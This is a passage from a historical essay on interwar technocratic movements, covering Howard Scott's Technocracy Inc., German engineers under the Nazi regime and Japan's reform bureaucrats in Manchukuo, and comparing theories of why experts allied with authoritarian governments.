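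A director would head each branch of industry and each public service. Directors would appoint the people below them, who would appoint their own subordinates, and so on down to the shop floor. The council of directors would choose a continental director from among its members and could remove him by a two-thirds vote. Nobody else would vote on anything, whereas Marinetti had wanted his twenty technicians to stand for election.

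The *Study Course* offered the Bell Telephone Company as a model. Bell's managers promoted people who could do the work, the telephones worked, and nobody thought that subscribers should elect the engineers. Scott's followers also liked the example of a streetcar whose passengers insist on riding on a dangerous outside platform. A politician would ban this and fine people, but an engineer would build a streetcar without a platform. Both examples make sense when everyone agrees about the purpose, but they are much less helpful when people disagree about where the streetcar should go. Bell also had to obey courts, regulators and legislatures, whereas the Technate would have had no authority above its own directors.

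In return for giving up elections, everyone would get an equal income for life. People would work from about age 25 to 45, four hours a day, with three days off after every four days of work. Much of this resembled Bellamy's *Looking Backward*, which also gave everyone an equal income and modeled industry on an army.

The income would take the form of energy certificates. Suppose a community of 1,000 people has 12 million kilowatt-hours of energy available in a year. The engineers first set aside 4 million for maintaining factories, building new ones and running public services. They divide the other 8 million equally, so each person receives certificates for 8,000 kilowatt-hours. Goods cost whatever energy went into them. If a shoe factory uses 25 kilowatt-hours for each pair, and the leather and transport take another 15, a pair costs 40 and leaves the buyer with 7,960.

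The shop would cancel the 40 units instead of keeping them as it would money, so no shopkeeper could grow rich. Nobody could lend certificates, give them away or save them, because each would carry its owner's identity and expire at the end of the period. Planners would use the cancelled certificates to see what kind of shoe had sold, and where, so that they could make more of it. The same records would have shown the directors everything that each citizen consumed.

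Temple identified the weak point in this scheme, which is that energy is only one of the things that can be scarce. He gave the example of a hand-sewn dress, which may take less energy to make than a factory-made one. If the hand-sewn dress is priced at 5 kilowatt-hours and the factory dress at 20, nearly everybody will want the hand-sewn one. But there are only so many seamstresses, and the shop cannot raise the price, because it is fixed by the energy used to make the dress. The planners would have to ration the dresses another way, such as by waiting list. Scott answered that the Technate would produce so much that such shortages would hardly matter. That may be true of bread, but it is much less likely for dresses that take days of skilled work.

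### Obedience, grey suits and three per cent

Technocracy Inc. already worked much as the Technate was supposed to. Headquarters issued instructions and the local sections, each with at least twenty-five members, carried them out. *A Totalitarian Fantasy* (Temple, 1944) found that the by-laws described the duties of many officials but contained no procedure for choosing the director-in-chief. When someone asked Scott how he had got the job, he said, "I got here first". Headquarters kept the membership figures secret even from members. There is no good evidence for a later claim of half a million members in California alone.

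New recruits took the *Study Course* one evening a week for fifteen to twenty weeks. Members who asked what to do next were usually told to study more. In March 1935 Scott ordered the expulsion of anyone who involved the organisation in politics, local or otherwise, before it was ready. He added that if Technocracy Inc. ever took political action, it would be the last, because it would abolish politics. That June the Vancouver section's magazine, *Technocracy Digest*, announced that the leaders had plans they could not yet reveal. It said that when the orders came, "every Technocrat who is a Technocrat will obey without question", but that this would not be slavish obedience, because members would understand the reasons.

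The organisation already had a salute, official colours (red and grey) and an emblem called the Monad. During a lecture tour in 1937, Scott wore a grey suit and drove a grey car with red-lined wheels, and members began to copy him. The *Digest* recommended that everyone wait for official specifications. Temple dates the uniform to 1939, so members may have been copying Scott before it became official. Adair thinks the idea started among ordinary members, which was unusual in an organisation where nearly everything came from headquarters.

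In the autumn of 1937 an editorial in the *Digest* claimed that only about three per cent of the continent's people, or roughly five million, had the brains and training to become Technocrats. The rest, it said, would never understand the programme and did not need to. The *Study Course* had already used biology to argue against democracy, but the editorial applied the argument to recruitment. It flattered members and gave them a reason not to worry about everyone who had not joined. Scott's people named no study as the source of the figure, and their membership was always far below five million.

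### The date of the collapse

Secret plans were easier to accept when members thought they would need them soon. Scott first said that the price system could not last beyond 1940. In May 1935, while members in Vancouver were arguing about whether to become politically active, the *Digest* moved the date forward to 1937, explaining that "Howard Scott does not guess at things. He knows."

The new date made the movement more active. In February the Vancouver section had held four regular activities a week, but by July its office was busy day and night. In October 1936 the *Digest* quietly changed the prediction to "sometime between now and 1940". A 1938 pamphlet gave the latest date as around 1943.

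No one seems to have quit the movement over the lack of a collapse in 1937. Adair places its peak in 1938–1940, well after newspapers had declared it dead. The director of education at Port Moody, near Vancouver, recalled visiting study groups six nights a week because there was so little time to prepare people for the crisis. After 1940 members could say that war spending had rescued the price system. That explanation is reasonable enough, since many economists also credit the war with ending the Depression, but Scott had not predicted the rescue.

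Adair compares Scott's followers to religious movements that expect the end of the world. People who are sure the old order will fall by itself have little reason to overthrow it. Scott's prophecy therefore made members work very hard and directed nearly all of that work into study classes.

### What the course did to opinions

In 1938–39 the social researcher A. W. Jones surveyed attitudes to business in Akron, Ohio, the centre of the American rubber industry. He interviewed two groups of Scott's followers, one just starting the *Study Course* and one that had finished it. Jones scored their approval of corporate property rights on a scale from 0 to 32. The beginners averaged 11.9, about the same as a random sample of the city's residents, while the graduates averaged 2.9.

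Jones believed that the course had turned ordinary citizens into a unique type. He may have been right, but he compared two different groups instead of following the same people through the course. Beginners who liked corporations may have dropped out rather than spend twenty weeks studying an argument they disliked. Either way, the organisation's trained members were far more hostile to corporate property than their neighbours were. The score did not measure whether they had also become more obedient.

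### Isolationism and the Canadian ban

Within a day of Britain's declaration of war in September 1939, Scott telegraphed Canada's prime minister, William Lyon Mackenzie King, that Technocracy Inc. opposed conscripting Canadians for any war outside North America and would hold violators responsible. A pamphlet from the same period declared that "Technocracy has no objections to Europeans killing off Europeans". According to Temple, Scott also wrote that Hitler's regime embodied the will of the German people, and predicted that Germany's technically advanced continental order would defeat the British Empire.

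Scott had been telling audiences that neither the United States nor Canada would soon be able to discuss war without his organisation's permission. The Canadian government took such statements more seriously than they deserved. On 21 June 1940, the day before France signed its armistice with Germany, it banned Technocracy Inc. by order-in-council, a decree that needs no vote in parliament. Mackenzie King told the House of Commons that the movement aimed, among other things, to overthrow the government by force. Scott's talk of secret plans and last political actions gave King some grounds for the claim, but there is no evidence that the Canadian sections, which had organised many study classes, had prepared an uprising.

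The police confiscated the files of the Vancouver section. Scott told Canadian members to accept the ban, which disappointed some who had believed his telegram. That October the police arrested several people for belonging to an illegal organisation, including Joshua Haldeman, a chiropractor and former leader of the section in Regina, Saskatchewan. Haldeman moved to South Africa in 1950. His daughter Maye is the mother of Elon Musk, so present-day comparisons between Musk and the technocracy movement often mention Haldeman. Musk was two when Haldeman died, and the family connection alone is poor evidence about Musk's politics.

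The government lifted the ban on 15 October 1943. By then Scott had dropped his opposition to conscription and was calling for it to be greatly expanded.

### Total Conscription

The new programme, which headquarters published in July 1940, called for conscripting "Men, Machines, Material and Money". Everyone between 18 and 65 would serve under military-style command for a soldier's pay of about $50 a month. The government would direct all industry and suspend profits. The plan would also abolish state and local governments, foreign-language newspapers, radio programmes and clubs, and shops that sold alcohol. These measures would last until six months after the war.

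The plan was probably not as hard on owners as on workers. Adair describes it as nationalisation, but Temple, quoting the organisation's 1942 pamphlet, shows that owners would keep their property and regain control of it after the war. Workers would give up collective bargaining and stop paying union dues. In the pamphlet, the organisation also wrote that national service should become permanent.

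Scott denied that Total Conscription was a way of introducing the Technate. Adair does not believe him, with good reason, since Scott had called the plan a "transitional device to usher in" a new social order in July 1940. On 31 December 1941, three weeks after the United States entered the war, headquarters urged Roosevelt to appoint a director-general of defence and proposed Scott for the post. Newspaper advertisements and radio broadcasts followed across the country. The public response was so hostile that Scott withdrew the proposal and blamed it on local sections.

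The campaign cost at least $50,000, by Scott's estimate, and perhaps twice that. Many people assumed that he had a rich backer. Adair notes that other researchers looked for one without success, although the organisation's secrecy makes it impossible to rule one out. The anthropologist Margaret Mead, an old friend of Scott's, asked him about it over dinner and concluded that members had pooled their savings. This is plausible, because in 1947 the Vancouver section, which probably had no more than a few hundred members, raised the $19,000 it still owed on its building in about a month.

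### Was it fascist?

Commentators in 1942 widely called the revived movement American fascism. Temple made the case in more detail two years later. He described uniformed guards around Scott, huge stage backdrops showing the Monad, and followers who called Scott "the Chief". He quoted by-laws that barred "aliens and Asiatics" from membership, and said Black Americans could join, if at all, only on a segregated basis. Scott wanted to see "alien cultural intrusions annihilated", and wrote that South Americans respected only ruthless force. As a Marxist, Temple expected Scott to gather the discontented middle class and then serve big business, as he thought Hitler had.

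The uniforms are the weakest part of this evidence, since the Boy Scouts also had uniforms and a salute. Technocracy Inc. claimed to have been the first organisation to protest against the straight-arm salute that American schoolchildren gave the flag. Scott regularly denounced fascism, which he defined as a last-ditch defence of the price system, and in a 1934 pamphlet the organisation declared that it made no distinction of race, creed or colour. But if Temple quoted the by-laws accurately, they are better evidence than the pamphlet, because they determined who could join.

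A more serious objection to the label is that Scott cared mainly about organising production efficiently, and that the movement lacked the ethnic and nationalist fervour on which fascism depended. This fairly describes the Energy Survey and the *Study Course*, which spends its first 120 pages on atoms, engines and pig iron. It fits the Scott of 1939–1942 much less well. His plans to close every foreign-language newspaper and fraternal club in the country had little to do with efficient production. However, he also wanted to merge the United States with Canada, Mexico and Central America, which is unusual for a nationalist.

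The movement entirely lacked three other features of Paxton's definition of fascism: a cult of violence, a mass party and collaboration with traditional elites. Temple looked hard for resemblances to the Nazis but reported no attacks on opponents. Scott did not want a mass party. He predicted five million potential members and warned that everyone else was too stupid. No industrialist is known to have supported him, and the graduates in Akron were poorly suited to defending corporate property. Technocracy Inc. was authoritarian and, by 1940, openly hostile to foreigners, but its style and prejudices were closer to fascism than its politics were.

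### Why it never took power

The historian William Akin argues that the technocracy movement declined because its leaders never worked out a political theory of how to achieve the change they wanted. He disagrees with the common explanation that Roosevelt's New Deal gave Americans a democratic way out of the Depression. Adair's evidence supports Akin. Scott refused to run candidates, make alliances or organise strikes, and in 1933 his followers were already asking him what they were supposed to do.

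Scott also failed to meet either of Veblen's conditions. He got extensive publicity but wasted most of it at the Hotel Pierre, and he made no serious attempt to reach an understanding with industrial workers, whom he regarded as obsolete. The American Engineering Council condemned the movement in January 1933, and Technocracy Inc. never recruited or kept enough technicians to run a large factory, let alone the continent it hoped to govern. Its members believed they could persuade specialists to stay at their posts when the expected collapse came.

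The remaining possibility was a patron in government. Technocracy Inc. claimed in 1934 that an emissary of Roosevelt's had approached it and that it had declined because the approach was political. By 1941 Scott was offering Roosevelt the whole organisation, with himself in charge of defence, but he received no appointment. A weak government might have been tempted by a disciplined body of volunteers with a comprehensive plan, but Roosevelt had just won his third election and already had plenty of engineers.

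In the summer of 1947, a motorcade of several hundred grey cars, trucks and trailers drove from Los Angeles to Vancouver, accompanied by grey motorcycles and a small grey aeroplane. Five thousand people paid a dollar each to hear Scott speak. When local reporters asked about the uniforms and the cars, he wondered aloud how they would feel when fifty times that number rolled in. The movement split again the following year, and its activity then declined.

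## Engineers and planners in Nazi Germany and wartime Japan

Howard Scott never found a patron in government. The engineers and planners who served Hitler and Japan's wartime cabinets were much better placed, because many already worked in ministries, large firms or professional associations that those governments needed. Few belonged to a utopian movement. They mostly wanted the state to give them work, status and the authority to organise industry, and they got a good deal of each.

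### Reactionary modernism

The historian Jeffrey Herf uses the term "reactionary modernism" to describe enthusiasm for technology combined with rejection of liberal democracy and the Enlightenment. *Reactionary Modernism* (Herf 1984) explains that educated Germans contrasted *Kultur*, the spiritual life of the nation, with *Zivilisation*, the commercial and rationalist world of France, Britain and the United States. Machines seemed to belong to *Zivilisation*, so engineers who wanted the same standing as lawyers and professors tried to prove that machines were part of *Kultur*.

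They did much of this in *Technik und Kultur*, the journal of the union of engineers with university degrees. A typical issue combined an essay on Nietzsche or Schopenhauer with remarks on the cultural value of a new railway station or ship. Carl Weihe, the editor from 1921 to 1934, argued that engineers thought in images, as painters do, rather than in the abstract concepts of philosophers and jurists. He later praised Hitler for speaking from an overflowing heart rather than with clever reasoning.

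Heinrich Hardensett, an engineer, developed the political argument most fully in a 1932 book. He contrasted "capitalist man", who lives among numbers and cares only whether a product makes money, with "technical man", who builds lasting bridges and dams and values them for their use and form. On this account, capitalism was spoiling technology, and engineers needed a strong state to rescue it. A person could hold much of this view without being a Nazi. The physicist Friedrich Dessauer also blamed commerce for the misuse of technology, but he favoured compromise between the classes and left Germany after Hitler came to power.

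Gottfried Feder, an engineer and early member of the Nazi party, gave the argument an antisemitic form. He divided capital into "creative" capital, such as Krupp's steelworks, and "parasitic" capital, which he identified with Jewish financiers. This distinction let the party denounce capitalism without threatening German industrialists. In 1934 Hardensett adopted Feder's two terms in an essay for the collection *The Mission of the Engineers in the New State*.

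The writer Ernst Jünger, a much-decorated infantry officer, became interested in technology through fighting in the First World War. *Antimodernism, Reactionary Modernism and National Socialism* (Rohkrämer, 1999) describes how he volunteered in 1914 in search of adventure and found that courage counted for little against a machine gun. He eventually concluded that a nation could be powerful only if it accepted everything that technology required. In *The Worker* (1932), he predicted a new type of human being who would treat even his own body as raw material for work. State experts would run people and machines as one system, and these states would fight one another. He also foresaw torpedoes with human pilots. Jünger shared Marinetti's taste for war and machines, but in 1933 he refused a seat in the literary academy that the Nazis had just purged.

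Herf calls it paradoxical to reject the Enlightenment and embrace technology, but Rohkrämer doubts that the combination was so strange. He argues that authoritarian governments often modernise, and that Germany's army, farmers' lobby and radical nationalists had largely accepted technology before 1914. In his account, the First World War added the belief that the state had to plan the whole economy. He also finds the Nazi regime much less technocratic than Jünger, because it used technology pragmatically and often inconsistently.

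Rohkrämer is right that a liking for machines needs no special German explanation. But the engineers' writings that Herf studied help to answer the narrower question of how an engineer could regard the Nazi party as friendly to his profession when some Nazis talked constantly about soil and peasants.

### The German technocracy movement

Germany also had a small technocracy movement. The Deutsche Technokratische Gesellschaft (German Technocratic Society), founded in 1932, wanted industry to produce for human needs instead of profit, much as Veblen had. Hardensett (1933) wrote the preface to the first issue of its journal, *Technokratie*, and was still answering critics there in 1934.

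Hardensett's political beliefs are therefore hard to establish. Herf treats him as one of the clearest reactionary modernists, whereas Rohkrämer, who calls him the movement's most active voice, describes his outlook in 1932 as international and pacifist. Two years later, Hardensett credited the Nazi state with the idealism that engineers had long sought. He may have changed his mind, but praise published under a dictatorship is weak evidence of belief, and he may instead have hoped to protect a vulnerable organisation.

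The society disappeared in 1937. According to Herf, members who took production for human needs seriously had grown more uncomfortable with the regime, above all after it announced the Four-Year Plan of 1936, which directed the economy towards rearmament. They had almost nothing to bargain with, since Hitler could recruit engineers through much larger associations.

### The capture of the engineers' association

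The largest of these was the Verein Deutscher Ingenieure (VDI), or Association of German Engineers, with about 30,000 members. On 26 April 1933 Feder and his followers burst into a board meeting and demanded that the VDI make him chairman. The industrialists on the board thought him too left-wing and hostile to business, but the VDI's directors gave him a letter promising to meet his demands.

According to the historian Wolfgang König's *„Nazifizierung“ und „Entnazifizierung“ der Ingenieure* (2024), Heinrich Schult, a 36-year-old director at the electrical company AEG, then lobbied Hitler's deputy, Rudolf Hess, and other senior Nazis against Feder. According to a note in the files, Hitler did not want an election under pressure and did not mind who won. On 9 May the association's council chose Schult by acclamation. Schult had been a Nazi party member since 1931, and most of the people on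 his list were also members.

The VDI had kept out a Nazi whom industry feared by accepting one whom industry could work with. It then carried out much of the regime's programme without waiting for orders, which König calls "self-coordination". In 1933 it dismissed its Jewish employees, stopped admitting German Jews and gave the chairman power to appoint and dismiss the board.

In 1935 the VDI asked its 53 district branches about Jewish engineers who were already members. Eighteen branches wanted to expel them, and only one objected to a general expulsion. The association began preparing the expulsions before the Reich Citizenship Law of that September, and afterwards dropped the members from its lists. Max Jakob, a physicist who had edited one of its research journals, noticed in January 1936 that his free periodicals had stopped coming and had to write to the association to learn why.

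Fritz Todt, a civil engineer who had joined the Nazi Party in the early 1920s, completed the absorption in 1937 by merging the VDI and the other technical associations into a single Nazi league. The associations could still manage their own money and technical work, but Todt announced that the party would have the final say over their statutes and appointments.

### Todt and Speer

Todt had defeated Feder in a contest that lasted about a year. Hitler had put Todt in charge of building the motorways in 1933, and by the summer of 1934 he controlled all the main technical organisations. Feder lost most of his posts and became a professor of town planning in Berlin. His attacks on finance had been useful before 1933, but they were a nuisance to a government that wanted weapons from big industry.

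Todt became chairman of the VDI in 1939 and armaments minister in 1940. He set up committees in which engineers from private firms decided how to make particular weapons and which factories should produce them. After Todt died in a plane crash in February 1942, Hitler gave the ministry to his architect, Albert Speer, who extended this system. Hanns Benkert, the VDI's next chairman, worked on one of the ministry's armaments commissions. The historian Karl-Heinz Ludwig, whom König quotes, called this a seizure of power by the engineers in the war economy.

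Weapons production roughly tripled between early 1942 and the summer of 1944. Speer took much of the credit, although part of the increase came from factories that Germany had begun to build before his appointment. The increase also depended on forced labour. By 1944 more than seven million foreign civilians and prisoners of war were working in Germany, most of them forced to, and concentration camp prisoners were assembling V-2 rockets underground.

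In his memoirs, Speer presented himself as an apolitical technocrat who had concentrated on his own affairs and ignored what was going on around him. But his ministry asked for the forced workers, so their treatment was one of those affairs. He had also joined the Nazi Party in 1931 and designed the settings for its rallies. He had strong reasons to describe himself as apolitical, having served twenty years in prison for war crimes and crimes against humanity.

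### Ideas, careers and contracts

Many German engineers probably fit Speer's description of himself as an apolitical technician better than he did. Herf concedes that perhaps a majority took no interest in the debate about technology and culture. In 1933 Germany had about 300,000 engineers, counting architects and chemists, and around 7,000 belonged to the Nazi party, roughly the same proportion as among Germans generally. In that year's student elections, the Nazis won 41 per cent of the vote at technical universities and 48 per cent elsewhere. The number of engineers in the party doubled after 1933, but membership grew faster in the other middle-class professions.

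Self-interest explains much of why engineers worked for the Nazi regime. In 1932 only a fifth of graduates from the technical universities found jobs as engineers. Hitler then ordered roads, aircraft and synthetic fuel, and by 1938 the VDI was warning of a serious shortage of engineers. Someone who had been unemployed in 1932 did not need a philosophical reason to accept a job designing aircraft engines.

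Herf replies that engineers stayed loyal even when Nazi policy harmed technical work. Some physicists campaigned against relativity as "Jewish physics", and twice as many chemical patents were awarded in 1932 as in any of the next five years. Schult later complained that the government had neglected free research and expected discoveries on command. But König points out that the VDI criticised such policies to make the system work better. Engineers who disagreed also had good reasons to keep quiet. Career concerns and fear can explain most of the obedience. Ideas mattered more among the leaders, including Todt and Hans Kölzow, the VDI's director from 1938 to 1940. Kölzow later took part in mass murder in eastern Europe as an SS officer.

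### Planning Manchuria

In Japan, the most influential planners were civil servants. In *Planning for Empire*, the historian Janis Mimura (2011) follows the "reform bureaucrats" who tried to remake the state in the 1930s and 1940s. Most had graduated from Tokyo Imperial University, and several of the leading ones had studied law. They worked closely with army staff officers.

Their great opportunity came in Manchuria, which the Japanese army seized from China in 1931 and turned into the puppet state of Manchukuo. The officers in charge wanted heavy industry for a future war, probably against the Soviet Union, but distrusted Japan's large business groups. They borrowed the idea of a five-year plan from the Soviets, with help from Miyazaki Masayoshi, an economist who had studied in Moscow.

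Kishi Nobusuke, a commerce ministry official who had studied the rationalisation of German industry, arrived in Manchukuo in 1936 to run industrial policy. A plan that began the following year set targets for steel, coal, electricity and vehicles. When full-scale war with China broke out in July 1937, the planners roughly doubled its budget. They generally assigned each important industry to one special company.

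Kishi and the army recruited Ayukawa Yoshisuke, an engineer who had founded Nissan, to run much of heavy industry. He moved his holding company to Manchukuo, where the government took half the shares and left him to manage it. Ayukawa was counting on American capital and machinery, but little of either arrived. Output rose in several industries, although the plan missed many of its targets.

The planners could move fast because Manchukuo had no elected parliament and its inhabitants could not object. Chinese labourers, many of them coerced, did most of the mining and construction, and large numbers died. The historian Mark Driscoll emphasises this exploitation in writing about Kishi and Ayukawa. Martin Dusinberre, reviewing Mimura's book, welcomes her close study of the administration as a counterweight. The two accounts are compatible, since an efficient administration could exploit people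 on a much larger scale.

### What "techno-fascism" means

Mimura calls the reform bureaucrats' programme "techno-fascism". She means an authoritarian order in which technocrats rule, the state merges with private business, and owners no longer control their capital. The programme included expansion abroad because the planners wanted an Asian bloc that could supply its own raw materials.

The electricity industry shows how ownership could be separated from control. Okumura Kiwao, a communications official whom Mimura treats as one of the movement's main ideologues, promoted a law that parliament passed in 1938. It required power companies to hand over major plants and transmission lines to a new national company in exchange for shares. The power companies kept a claim to the profits, but the government decided how to run the system.

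At least some of these officials would have accepted the word "fascism" in Mimura's label. In a review titled *Praise, where it's due, for Japanese fascism*, Hoffman (2011) quotes one who declared in the early 1930s that "the spirit of the civilization and politics of mankind is fascist ideology". Paxton, however, regards wartime Japan as an expansionist military dictatorship rather than a fascist regime, chiefly because no mass fascist party took power there. Mimura's term describes the planners' aims better than the Japanese state as a whole, where they had to compete with generals, courtiers and industrialists. It also differs from the current use of "technofascism" for the political power of technology company owners, since the reform bureaucrats wanted to take control away from owners.

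### The New Order of 1940

Kishi returned to Tokyo in 1939 as vice-minister of commerce. The following summer a new prime minister, Prince Konoe Fumimaro, promised a "New Order" in politics and the economy, and Japan's political parties dissolved themselves. In September officials at the Cabinet Planning Board drafted an economic programme that would have extended the principle of the electricity law to the rest of industry. Managers would have put production ahead of profit and answered to the state instead of shareholders. The government would have limited dividends and directed each industry through a compulsory association.

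Business leaders attacked the draft as communism. The commerce minister, Kobayashi Ichizō, a railway entrepreneur and Kishi's superior, sided with them. In December the cabinet approved a much weaker version, which dropped the separation of ownership from management and accepted the profit motive. Kishi had to resign in January 1941, and over the next few months the police arrested several Planning Board officials as suspected communists. The new industrial associations went ahead, but executives from the big firms they were supposed to control ran most of them.

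The planners were only partly defeated. In October 1941 General Tōjō Hideki became prime minister and brought Kishi back as commerce minister. A 1943 law made the heads of munitions companies responsible to the government for production, which gave the planners some of what they had failed to get in 1940. Kishi then quarrelled with Tōjō over the conduct of the war and helped bring down his cabinet in July 1944.

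The Americans held Kishi for three years as a suspected war criminal but never put him on trial. He became prime minister in 1957. Shiina Etsusaburō, who had worked with him in Manchuria, later served as foreign minister. According to a review of *Planning for Empire* in *East Asian Science, Technology and Society*, these officials were better able to advance their vision of a society led by middle-class experts after Japan's defeat than before it. They now had to pursue it in a country with elections and legal trade unions, where the public could force a leader out, as the inhabitants of Manchukuo could not. Kishi resigned in 1960 after mass protests over a security treaty with the United States.

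### Who steered policy

Japan's reform bureaucrats had more influence over policy than Germany's engineers. They drafted laws, chose which industries to build and sat in the cabinet, whereas the VDI mostly found technical ways to meet aims that Hitler had set. By Herf's figures, engineers held about 13 per cent of leadership positions in Germany in the mid-1930s, compared with 56 per cent for lawyers. Todt and Speer had great power over how weapons were produced but depended on Hitler's favour, while Kishi could lose his job, side with other politicians and return to office.

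Experts in both countries expected to lose the war, but neither group could stop it. In the summer of 1941, young officials, officers and company employees at Japan's Total War Research Institute formed a mock cabinet, simulated a war with the United States and concluded that Japan would lose. Tōjō, then war minister, dismissed the result as a desk exercise, and Kishi was in the cabinet that declared war in December. On 29 November 1941, according to the steel manager Walter Rohland, Todt told Hitler that Germany could no longer win the war by military means. Hitler declared war on the United States less than two weeks later, and Speer spent the next three years supplying the German war effort.

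## Which conditions produced the alliances

Many conditions recur in the histories of these movements, but few distinguish the groups that joined authoritarian governments from those that did not. The table compares eight groups. An independent base means votes, money or members that a group could keep without the government's help. Independent institutions are parliaments, courts, newspapers, unions and firms that can refuse the government.

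| Group | Belief in imminent collapse | Contempt for parliaments | Lack of an independent base | Regime's need for prestige or expertise | Strength of independent institutions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian Futurists | Partial; they hoped for revolution | Strong | Few voters, but Marinetti had money | Low to moderate; street fighters in 1919, prestige later | Weakening until 1922, then very low | Alliance, break, return, political absorption |
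| Russian Futurists | The old order had just fallen | Not a main theme | Severe | High in 1918, low by 1921 | Very low | Alliance, then loss of independence |
| Gastev's labour scientists | The old order had just fallen | Not a main theme | Severe | High in the 1920s | Very low | Alliance; the state shot Gastev and kept his institute |
| Older Soviet engineers | No | Not a main theme | Partial; they had a professional association | Very high | Very low | Service, mass arrests, then cooperation under threat |
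| American technocracy movement | Strong, with dates | Strong | Partial; members gave money, but it sought no votes | Very low | High | No alliance |
| Association of German Engineers | No | Mixed | Slight; 30,000 members and friends in industry | High | Collapsed in early 1933 | Alliance, then absorption |
| German Technocratic Society | Unclear | Unclear | Severe | Low | Collapsed in early 1933 | Some praise for the regime; gone by 1937 |
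| Japan's reform bureaucrats | No, but they expected war | Strong | Severe; they had only their government posts | High | Low in Japan, almost none in Manchukuo | Alliance with the army; some held office again after the war |

Expecting a collapse did not reliably lead to an alliance. Howard Scott's American followers expected one more firmly than any other group but formed no alliance, while German engineers and Japanese planners served dictatorships without predicting a collapse. A real collapse mattered more, because it removed the patrons, employers and courts that people had relied on. Contempt for parliaments was as strong in the American movement as in Italy or Japan. The question of parliament hardly arose in Russia, because the Bolsheviks had closed the elected Constituent Assembly after a single session in January 1918.

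A regime's need for prestige or expertise best fits the pattern of alliances. Governments allied with the groups they needed most, and neither the technocracy movement nor the German Technocratic Society had much that a government wanted. But need does not explain everything. Stalin's government needed its engineers more than any other regime did, yet it arrested thousands of them.

### The promise of class peace

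The escape from class conflict that Maier describes helps explain why politicians found technical experts attractive. If a factory earns 100, of which the workers get 60 and the owners 40, a raise of 10 for the workers costs the owners 10. If better methods increase earnings to 150, the workers can have 90 and the owners 60, so both gain. A politician who believed this did not have to take either side.

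Mussolini's movement could easily use this promise. It added that the conflict that mattered was between nations, with Italy as a proletarian nation among richer powers, and that war veterans had as good a claim to lead as engineers.

The weakness of the idea is that somebody still has to decide how to divide the 150. In 1920, when German labour was demanding public control of the coal mines, the industrialist Hugo Stinnes proposed a grand scheme of self-administration that would have given his own companies public authority in the name of productivity. Maier concludes that people who used industrial utopias to deny the importance of power ended up subordinating themselves to those who had it, and perhaps wanted to.

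The promise of class peace cannot have been enough to produce an alliance with a dictator. If it had been, the United States would have been in the most danger, because by Maier's own account the belief in efficiency spread through almost all of American culture but only parts of Europe. Instead, Herbert Hoover, the best-known American engineer in politics, won the presidency in 1928 and left office after voters rejected him in 1932.

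Much of the explanation must therefore lie in Maier's other condition, a parliament that seems to work badly, and France is a good test of it. In 1919 a journalist writing under the name Lysis attacked parliament and called for the representation of professional groups, but his followers did badly in the elections. The businessman Ernest Mercier attracted much more interest after a divided left-wing majority had floundered in the mid-1920s. His Redressement Français was an association of economic experts who claimed to stand above party politics. The French Republic nevertheless lasted until Germany defeated it in 1940. Some of the business politicians who shared Mercier's outlook then worked for the authoritarian government at Vichy. Parliamentary paralysis had given would-be technocrats a bigger audience, but they had no dictatorship to work for until France was defeated.

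Maier's theory therefore explains the appeal of experts better than it explains whom they served. None of this refutes him, since he set out to explain why Europeans liked American ideas about production, and his essay ends with the Depression.

### James Scott's four elements

In *Seeing Like a State*, published in 1998, the political scientist James C. Scott (no relation to the movement's leader) asks why so many well-meant plans to improve society ended in catastrophe. He has in mind cases such as Soviet collectivisation and the forced resettlement of villagers in Tanzania. He argues that a full disaster needs four elements at once:

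- **Administrative ordering.** Officials simplify society so that they can see and manage it, with land registers, standard measures and permanent surnames. Governments need such tools to provide welfare, but can also use them to round up a minority.
- **High-modernist ideology.** High modernism is his name for excessive confidence that a scientific plan can redesign society, including people's habits.
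- **An authoritarian state.** The government is willing and able to force the plan on people.
- **A prostrate civil society.** War, revolution, economic collapse or colonial rule has left people too weak to resist.

Manchukuo fits this description very well. The Italian Futurists do not, because Marinetti was very confident but had little interest in registers or plans. The technocracy movement had the first two elements in an extreme form, since its energy certificates would have recorded every purchase on the continent, but it had no way to force anyone to use them.

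James Scott describes three barriers to such schemes in liberal democracies. People believe in a private sphere that officials should leave alone. Private firms make up much of the economy, which is also too complex for anyone to manage in detail. Above all, working representative institutions let people punish a government that ignores them. He compares this with the economist Amartya Sen's argument that rulers, who do not go hungry themselves, may do little about a famine unless newspapers report it and voters can remove them.

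The economist J. Bradford DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, reads James Scott's book as a late victory for the free-market Austrian school over central planning, and says every economist will see it that way. But Scott explicitly denies that he is arguing for unrestrained markets, and points out that large-scale capitalism also standardises the world when that is profitable. The interwar record supports his caution. Business leaders weakened the Japanese planners' programme in 1940, but German industrialists helped put a Nazi they could work with at the head of the engineers' association.

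His theory better explains what happened to the people living under these plans than why planners joined dictators. An authoritarian state is one of the theory's conditions, so the theory cannot also explain why an engineer would work for one.

### Finding a sponsor

James Scott's account of the architect Le Corbusier comes closer to an answer. Le Corbusier drew up enormous plans for Paris, Algiers, Buenos Aires and other cities. They required more money and political determination than almost any government had, and hardly any were built. He made "The Plan: Dictator" the first of his principles of urbanism. He worked under two regimes with very different ideologies, on designs in Soviet Russia between 1928 and 1936 and later for Marshal Pétain's government at Vichy.

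In its simplest form, the patronage explanation is that a movement without votes or money looks for a sponsor, who takes it on if it has something he needs. This accounts for Mayakovsky's and Gastev's dependence on the Soviet state, and for Marinetti's return to Fascism once Mussolini had positions to give. It also explains how people with different politics could make similar bargains.

Patronage is a weaker explanation for the Association of German Engineers, which had members, money and influential friends in 1933 and gave in within weeks. Its leaders had a good deal to lose, and many of them liked the new government. Patronage also cannot explain Marinetti's loyalty in 1943, when Mussolini had almost nothing left to offer him. Belief and fear must also be part of the explanation.

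Planners who needed a sponsor did not have to turn to a dictator. Moellendorff took a post in the German republic, and Harold Loeb's rival technocrats accepted federal money for their survey. Dictators had some advantages as sponsors. They could give a planner a whole region to work on and ignore the people who lived there, and they tended to eliminate competing sponsors. But many of the people in the table probably served authoritarian governments mainly because those governments ruled where they lived.

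Howard Scott's organisation met most of the conditions on the movement's side, and by 1941 it was asking for office. But Roosevelt had no use for it, and no would-be dictator is known to have made it an offer, so we cannot tell whether its members would have refused one.

Roosevelt could also hire engineers without taking on their leader. Many engineers were unemployed when his government set up the Tennessee Valley Authority in 1933, and the government used unusually strict tests to select the best, according to Asterisk's *The First Prophet of Abundance*.

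### The Tennessee Valley Authority

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) was a federal corporation with an ambitious technocratic task. It was supposed to control floods, produce electricity, restore eroded soil and fight malaria across a river basin touching seven states, where incomes were about half the national average. James Scott calls it "the United States' high-modernist experiment".

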